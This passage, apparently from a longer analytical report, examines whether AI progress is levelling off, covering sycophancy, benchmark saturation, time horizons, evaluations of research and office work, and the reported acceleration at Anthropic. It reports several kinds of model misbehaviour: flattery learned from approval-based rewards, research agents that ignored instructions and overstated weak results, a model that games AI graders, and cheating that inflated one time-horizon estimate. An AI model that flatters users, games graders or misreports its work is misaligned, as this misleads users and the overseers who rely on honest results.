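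Longer conversations didn't reliably help. Some models asked good questions and corrected themselves, but in another version of Caleb's story, Mistral 3.5 first saw nothing wrong with him, then reversed its view after the user described more of his helpful behaviour in a suspicious tone.

### When approval is the reward

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It is a predictable result of training on approval, and a slight preference among raters is enough to produce a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two equally good replies 60% of the time. By the reward-model formula, the flattering reply earns ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more reward. Under the usual training objective, with its penalty on change, the ideal result multiplies the odds of flattery by

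e^(difference in reward / β)

With β at 0.1, that is about 58. A model that originally flattered people half the time would then flatter them about 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the reply without flattery.

Real training does not reach this ideal, but the tendency is well documented. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

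Users' approval is an especially bad guide to the quality of advice about a quarrel, because the other person in the quarrel doesn't rate it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the chatbot's replies more highly and were more willing to use it again.

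The models did learn a social task that had a score, and became very good at it. That task was winning the approval of the person they were talking to. The Google experiment suggests one remedy: rewarding an assistant for identifying the true motive, whether or not the user likes the answer. This works only when somebody knows the true motive, and in real disputes usually no outsider does.

### Winning once and getting along

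According to Zamani and colleagues, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described social intelligence in 1920 as the ability to understand and manage people and "act wisely in human relationships". The contests mainly test the ability to manage people. Success in them, as on the bar exam, is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person. For example, Li's negotiators reached agreement almost every time without finding out what their partners wanted.

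Still, the winners' skill is part of social intelligence, and the third premise is wrong about that part. Deals, donations and changes of opinion can all be scored, and a small model can learn to bargain from those scores. The main thing the contests leave out is what happens later. Suppose two traders can divide £100 every month. A hard bargainer who takes £70 in the first month and loses the partner ends the year with £70, while one who takes £50 every month ends it with £600. Scoring the whole year would reward fairness without anyone having to define it.

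Relationships can therefore be scored too, but only slowly. A company could measure whether people still choose to work with an AI colleague after a year, but it couldn't repeat that year 80,000 times to train the colleague. It would need simulated people who react as real people do to, say, a fifth broken promise. Current models predict more confrontation than people do when someone breaks a social norm. Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, add that a simulation can match what people do and still get their reasons wrong. Someone who says nothing may be uninterested or afraid to speak, and a good colleague would treat the two differently.

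Even a year of real data could reward the wrong behaviour. Cheng's participants wanted to go back to the chatbot that flattered them, so counting return visits would favour flattery over friendship, because a friend who tells someone to apologise may not hear from them for a week.

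## Judgement without an answer key in research and office work

Clients and managers judge most office work by reading it, so measuring how well AI does it also takes human judgement. Researchers have asked experts to compare finished work, asked whether a client would accept it, counted votes from the public, and studied records of employees using AI on the job. The results vary widely with the method, even for models released around the same time.

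### Experts and clients

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For example, a nurse might supply a care plan and a lawyer a brief. Another expert in the same occupation then compared the professional's version with a model's, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI has since claimed 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

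This method is slow and only moderately reliable. A typical comparison took an expert more than an hour, so judging one model once on each of the 220 public tasks would take one expert over five working weeks. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI also offers an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

The experts also judge a document rather than what happens after somebody uses it. A September 2026 newsletter, *AI: Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None* (Parekh, 2026), repeats an example from Angela Aristidou of University College London, in which medical imaging systems with 98% accuracy on benchmarks caused delays in hospitals because the benchmarks ignored how a team of specialists reaches a decision. GDPval's tasks also come with a written request, and writing a good one involves some of the thinking needed for the task. Patwardhan and colleagues found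 that adding context to the request improved the models' results.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a client would accept the work. They took 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and small games, and gave the same instructions and files to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Human evaluators then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

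The gap between GDPval's 47.6% and the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% probably comes from the type of work rather than from better models, because the two came out within weeks of each other. Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects needed video, sound or 3D software that agents could barely operate. Some agents submitted corrupted files or left out part of the work. A client also won't accept an incomplete house plan, so one serious fault makes the whole project a failure. The 2.5% reflects weak technical skills as well as poor judgement, and after a year of rapid progress it is a bad guide to current agents.

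### Code that works and code that people want

In software, researchers can directly compare an automatic check with a person's decision. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a shared program, reviewed AI-written changes to their own projects. The agents that wrote these proposed changes, or pull requests (PRs), dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

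According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes. Because maintainers sometimes reject changes written by people too, METR included some of these and adjusted the results accordingly. According to daily.dev's summary, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, the share of changes that maintainers would accept was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

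Many of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, The Decoder reports, and others broke code elsewhere or were badly written. So people's dislike of otherwise correct code explains only some of the rejections. OpenAI found the same weakness in the tests of SWE-bench Pro, where incomplete fixes could pass some of them. Better tests would catch some of these faults without anyone having to score how much people like the code.

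METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to read comments on a rejected change and try again, as a human developer would. But the result makes benchmark scores a poor estimate of how much work an agent saves, since somebody has to find out which half of the passing changes to reject.

### Research questions that nobody has answered in public

AI research is a useful test of judgement because it includes both checkable and open-ended work. A program can measure whether a training run went faster, but not whether the experiment was worth doing. Benchmarks mostly cover checkable work. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) adds that most of them have no human baseline, or have one for only 8 or 40 hours of work. It also says that agents might solve textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

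Another approach is to send AI-written papers to a conference and see whether the reviewers accept them. One of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, scored high enough for acceptance at a 2025 workshop. But acceptance depends partly on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each of 20 weak papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one will get in.

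Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided both problems by asking people who had already spent months on the same question to judge the work. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model access, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web, but it couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

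The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The best individual score was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the paper on AI personas. The authors complained that there was no good reason for the choices of data and experiments, and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents had started with ideas close to those of the original authors. They tested them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, got negative results and presented these as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction much after that. They also ignored explicit instructions about the paper's length and how long to spend exploring, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

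Both agents had their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, as instructed. Across dozens of rounds, the reviewing systems never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. So AI systems could recognise much of what was wrong with the papers, but the agents didn't work out what to do about it. This weakness is narrower than a complete lack of judgement. Developers might be able to reduce it by using such reviews as a reward in training, with the usual risk of reward hacking.

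The sample was only two papers because each took days to grade. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and an author who has spent months on one approach may also be unfair to another. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so Claude or its harness was probably not the only cause. They released what they could of the agents' work so that other experts can check the grades.

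Neither model is among the strongest now, but the agents' failures are still good evidence that models in mid-2026 were far better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them, as the first premise predicts. It is unclear how much of this remains true for newer models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

### Votes from the public

Public votes are much cheaper. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". They vote for free because they get to use the models. The votes cover whatever people ask, though voters often can't tell whether a confident answer is true.

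People's ratings of a model can also change when the model doesn't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that couldn't change, either because the developer had frozen the version or because anyone could download the weights. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

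People's preferences between the models stayed much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Suppose two voters both rate one answer 6 out of 10 and another 7. A voter who expects at least a 5 will choose the second answer, while one who expects at least an 8 will call both bad, despite also thinking the second is better.

Chen and colleagues also found the change within individual voters, which suggests that new voters were not its only source. Among the 24,508 who appeared over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. People who first voted in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than those who had started in 2023. The rise persisted after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the question. These controls are imperfect, since the researchers had labels for the questions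 rather than the text, and they identified voters by internet address, which several people can share. The same answer got a worse verdict over time, though possibly because voters became better at noticing mistakes rather than more demanding.

Over the same period, the models on the site improved enough that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, going from 19.4% to 20.6%, so people's satisfaction did not reflect the improvement. Complaints that models have stopped getting better at open-ended work are therefore weak evidence of a plateau unless they compare old and new models directly.

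The drift also affects training, because an answer that a rater called acceptable in 2023 might have failed a year later. Chen and colleagues show that developers can correct for most of the drift by having people judge a few unchanged models every month. When the researchers estimated the drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### Records from inside the companies

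AI companies can also study records of what happens when their own staff give work to agents. These records already exist, they cover real tasks, and there are far more of them than any team of experts could grade. But outsiders can't check them, and the companies benefit when the results look good.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described how the company assesses its agents' work. An AI system reads the records and decides whether the agent succeeded, and a separate estimate gives the time a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which is reasonable but probably removes many of the tasks that depend most on judgement. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

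The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often agents succeeded on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied much more by kind of work. The table also includes figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

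| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents succeeded at communication more than twice as often as at writing code for running a model, the table's bottom row, even though the code can be tested and timed and communication has no answer key. But the tasks aren't equally hard. Writing an update for colleagues is easier than speeding up a system with millions of users, and an AI judge may count a merely adequate update as a success. The table gives reason to doubt that checkability alone predicts success, though it can't show how much checkability matters.

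The 29% for building environments is directly relevant to the forecast of a plateau. Environments are the practice tasks and scoring rules that reinforcement learning needs. If agents become good at building them, developers could turn more kinds of work into scored tasks without employing many more people.

OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI agents at choosing what to work on. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers said people came up with all the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce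 slop that needs close checking. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

These are opinions, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to be careful with OpenAI's finding that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have its newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

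Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's newest model at the time, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. Google reported that agents were automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved.

### Nine minutes, sixteen minutes and several hours

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these internal records with forecasts based on benchmarks in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He calculated that the 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete four times out of five, was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and unclear or impossible requests. The estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

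The six- and nine-hour figures are estimates from a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Among models that METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each extra five points on the index. Applying the rule to newer models assumes that the pattern continues beyond the range of METR's tests.

Part of the gap comes from measuring different people's time. METR's horizons use the time a generally skilled programmer needs, often on unfamiliar code. Naam notes that a specialist in the same area might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the system, a task it lists at 16 minutes could take METR's programmers well over two hours. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold.

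Unclear requests can reduce a model's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. On METR's tests, a model's 50% horizon is typically about five times its 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on clear requests, but 15% of the requests it gets at work are so unclear that it fails whatever it does. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it has to complete 94% of the rest. If its success rate follows the usual curve, it can do that only on tasks of up to 24 minutes. Its 80% horizon therefore falls from two hours to 24 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls from ten hours to about six and a half. If 20% of requests were that unclear, it could not reach 80% overall on tasks of any length.

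Naam's adjustment for OpenAI is meant to deal with this, and he says the uncertainty about it doesn't change his conclusions much. But a difference of a few percentage points can change the 16-minute figure a lot, so the 50% horizon is a safer comparison. OpenAI's 46% success on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours. A nine-hour horizon at 80% would normally correspond to about 45 hours at 50%, which is roughly 15 to 22 times as long. That gap is still large, but specialists' speed could explain most of it.

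Failures caused by missing context are harder to classify. An employee knows which results the team distrusts and which colleague to ask, while an agent often has only what somebody typed. The agent may be able to do the task once it has the missing information. But a good new employee would notice that information was missing and ask for it, so part of the failure is one of judgement. Benchmarks don't test this because they give every system a complete description of the task.

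Researchers also change which tasks they hand over as agents improve. Suppose half of the three-hour tasks they delegate are easy and half are hard, and a model succeeds on 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its average success rate is 50%. A better model then succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones, so researchers trust it with more hard tasks, until these make up 80% of the total. The average falls to 46% although the model improved on both kinds of task. The average can also rise without any improvement in the model, if researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain some of the rise it reported.

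Forecasters had expected some of this. Naam acknowledges that METR knew specialists would be faster than its programmers, and that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, had warned that benchmark times might differ greatly from real ones. The *AI 2027* team has since revised its forecasts, and can also reply that exponential growth makes even a large gap temporary. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months.

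Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than either the benchmarks or *AI 2027* implied. But OpenAI's own figures since March show that success on long tasks has risen quickly. Both can be true if a fairly constant share of requests fails for reasons unrelated to task length. A better model then completes many more long tasks, but its 80% horizon barely grows.

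Naam is right that people who hand over a day's work because a model has a nine-hour horizon will usually be disappointed. His figures are much weaker evidence that the models lack the underlying ability, because the figures also depend on the quality of the requests, the tools and the choice of tasks. A company could separate these factors by giving an agent the same real tasks twice, once as the researcher first typed them and once with everything a colleague would know. If the agent succeeded much more often the second time, missing context would be the main problem.

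### GPT-6.2 Astra

Users described a similar split between ability and judgement when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects such reactions in his newsletter, summed up the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. One user said it had finished a mathematics project they had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. At Every, a media and software company whose 30-person team tests new models on its own work, nobody who tried Astra switched back to it. The team found that it wrote worse than before and stopped too early when building software.

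Benchmarks did not show this. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using the Provider Adapter harness, and it also came first on TasteVal, which is supposed to measure taste in designing experiments. Mowshowitz notes that TasteVal may have serious problems and that its questions may have leaked. He also thinks the model is good at producing what an AI grader will like, which might not be what the user asked for. Training against model judges could cause this, but users' impressions aren't enough to establish that it did.

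The reports are anecdotes from people who chose to comment and knew which model they were using. They also conflict on writing quality, since one programmer found the model's judgement worse than that of the leading Claude models but its writing much clearer, while Every's team thought the writing had got worse. Rising expectations are less likely to explain these complaints than they would general grumbling, because many users were comparing the model directly with other current models, and comparisons on Chatbot Arena held steady.

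OpenAI partly agreed with the critics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and that upcoming releases would prioritize this. OpenAI had claimed large improvements in understanding what users intend when it launched the original GPT-6 Astra in September.

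## Whether current methods are levelling off

A model that gets a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but misreads what its users want could be evidence of rapid progress or of a plateau, depending on what "plateau" means. The sceptics' conclusion, that current methods will level off short of human ability, has the same ambiguity. People use the word for at least four things:

- a saturated test, on which the best systems score so close together that the test no longer separates them
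- a slower rate of gain, where abilities still grow but by less each year than before
- a general ceiling, where current methods stop improving at everything
- a ceiling on unscored abilities, where models keep improving at tasks that a program can check but stop improving at open-ended judgement and dealing with people

The sceptics' premises imply a limit only on abilities that tests don't score, since they allow scored skills to keep improving. In practice, sceptics often point to a flat benchmark or a disappointing release, and their opponents respond with rising test scores.

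When progress slows, it is hard to tell at the time whether it is approaching a ceiling. Suppose a model's ability grows by 16 points one year and 8 the next. Those two gains fit both a pattern with a ceiling and one without. If the yearly gain keeps halving, the total gain can never exceed 32 points. If the yearly gain is instead 16 divided by the number of the year (16, 8, 5.3, 4 and so on), the total grows without limit, though more and more slowly.

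### Saturated tests

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks, many of which developers use in their own reports. For each benchmark, they took the five best models and compared the gap between the first and fifth scores with the gap that chance could produce:

S = exp(−(Δ / SE)²)

Δ is the gap and SE is its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. S is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, S was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation.

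The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues count questions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model gets 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth gets 92%, counting the test as 20 questions gives a standard error of 7.8 points and a high S of 0.86. Counting all 400 gives a standard error of 1.7 points and a low S of 0.05. When they tried the full count, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the "nearly half" figure, which is rough.

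S also does not reflect whether the top models are bunched at 95% or at 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call bunching at a low score stagnation rather than saturation, but they admit that the two are often hard to distinguish in practice. Stagnation might come from a real limit of current models or from a noisy or faulty test.

Larger tests stayed useful for longer. Of the tests over five years old, 54.5% were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but this difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private did not seem to help, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

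Flat scores on a saturated benchmark are not evidence that models have stopped improving. The models may have mastered the task, or the test may be too small or too flawed to measure further gains. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains flawed problems.

### Joining tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids much of this problem by combining many tests of different difficulty. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

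score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model 20 points above the difficulty scores 98% and a model 30 points above scores 99.8%, so a 10-point difference in ability barely changes the score. On a test that is 20 points harder, the same two models score 50% and 88%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, which works because many models have taken several of the same tests. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

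On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. From September 2024 to September 2026 it rose by 14 points a year, so the faster pace continued.

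Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, to each of four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

The index's unit is partly arbitrary. Nobody can show that going from 150 to 160 is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 140, so whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on the scale. But a complete stop in progress would appear as a flat line on any reasonable scale, and nothing like that has happened.

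### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that the time a task takes a skilled person strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR runs each model on a large set of tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half.

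Understanding AI reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. This rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4, 40 minutes with o1, 3 hours with GPT-5 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

METR first put the doubling time at about seven months, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year. Its estimate has since become much shorter, partly because the tasks changed. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about 10-fold a year to 17-fold. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The models had not changed, so small differences in doubling time between reports mean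 little.

The newest values are the least reliable. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the task set has few very long tasks and that their lengths are often estimated rather than timed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of the tasks, so the data hardly constrained the upper limit of its time horizon, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By the summer, cheating had made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon even less certain.

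Another problem with the 80% horizon is that the curve used to estimate it has only two adjustable numbers, so the data for long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. METR (2026) warns that if a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, its estimated 80% horizon can fall. Readers could therefore mistake an improvement for a slowdown.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 in seven months, doubling about every four months. That is close to the reported trend,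 although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

The capabilities index gives a similar rate. As a rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the index, so a rise of 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but both measures rely mainly on tasks that a program can score.

### The pace inside Anthropic

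The best evidence that progress has sped up again is also the hardest to check, because it comes from Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR studied this data for 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the finding. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

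Epoch's index shows no such doubling over the same year, and unreleased models probably explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October.

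METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its very uncertain estimate that the use of AI in Anthropic's research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

If that is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on how much computing is used in training and how efficiently the methods use it. Suppose each contributed half of the old growth. If computing keeps growing at its old pace, doubling the total requires methods to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold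 gain takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra starts with a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises it to around 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. At OpenAI, researchers said they would trade a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If output were simply headcount times productivity per person, breaking even on that trade would mean the agents multiply productivity by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The companies differ, and people may have other reasons to keep their colleagues, but it is hard to believe that a team with a true 12-fold gain would stop at 40%.

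Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says was done to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose progress is accelerating. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the finding.

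METR also says the figure might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees with many of the conclusions. He adds that METR found AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

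### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Trends can continue for years and then stop, so forecasters also look for possible causes, such as developers running out of text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The usual reply is that reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check the answers rather than more human writing, since the model produces its own attempts. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although it isn't confident about this.

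The reply works much better for mathematics than for condolence letters, because models get most of their ability at tasks without a score from pre-training on human writing. If text runs out and growth comes mainly from checkable problems, scored abilities could keep improving while the others slow down. Outsiders will soon have a little more evidence. Zvi, in *AI #196*, notes that OpenAI has published how its pre-training perplexity improved over time and has asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely continuations.

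Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of computing. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that it yields very little information per unit of computing. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information, or a ten-thousandth of a bit per token.

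Developers could ignore this while reinforcement learning was a small part of training. When it uses 1% of the computing, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord therefore expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. His opponents can reply that a single bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than thousands of bits about word choice, and that developers can also reward intermediate steps. The trends up to November 2026 fit the opponents' view better, but Ord's forecast covers a period that has not started.

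Marcus and Sutskever emphasise weak generalisation as the cause. It would slow gains once developers run out of kinds of work for which practice problems are easy to build. Amodei expects enough variety to prevent this, but the small-model experiments on mathematics and chat showed only partial transfer. Weak generalisation would limit unscored abilities long before it limited mathematics or programming.

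Computing power also has to be paid for. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and that cost triples every year, it reaches $81 billion after four years and $243 billion after five. Revenue has kept up so far. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. No company can grow at that rate for long, because its revenue would soon exceed the output of the whole economy.

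Better methods can replace some of the computing, as they seem to have done at Anthropic. But computing kept growing, and METR found only that it did not grow faster than before. In Cotra's model, a halt in that growth would directly remove one source of progress and slow the other, better methods, by limiting experiments.

### The forecasting record

People have predicted a plateau many times, and others have predicted human-level machines just as confidently. The table includes forecasts by Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who helped invent deep learning, and by Elon Musk, who owns a company that develops it.

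| Date | Prediction | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton: deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Programs do well on some scans, but US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025 |
| January 2022 | LeCun: even a far larger language model won't learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table does | GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later |
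| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall and needs symbolic methods | Test scores rose sharply, though models still make confident mistakes |
| April 2024 | Musk: AI will probably be smarter than the smartest human in 2025, or within two years | No system was better than people at everything by either date |
| February 2025 | Critics of GPT-4.5: larger pre-training runs have stopped paying off | Reasoning models drove the next gains, and Google later credited better pre-training for part of Gemini 3's improvement |
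| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for the industry, though Amodei said in October 2025 that it was true of many teams at Anthropic |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: AI will greatly accelerate AI research by early 2027 | Ahead of schedule on METR's estimate for Anthropic, far behind on Naam's comparison of real tasks |
| August 2025 | Critics of GPT-5: progress is levelling off | The best score on Epoch's index rose 17 points in 13 months |
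| November 2025 | Sutskever: current methods will go some distance and then peter out | No slowdown in the first year, but he gave no date |
| January 2026 | Cotra: the longest 50% horizon will be about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February and about 40 by autumn |

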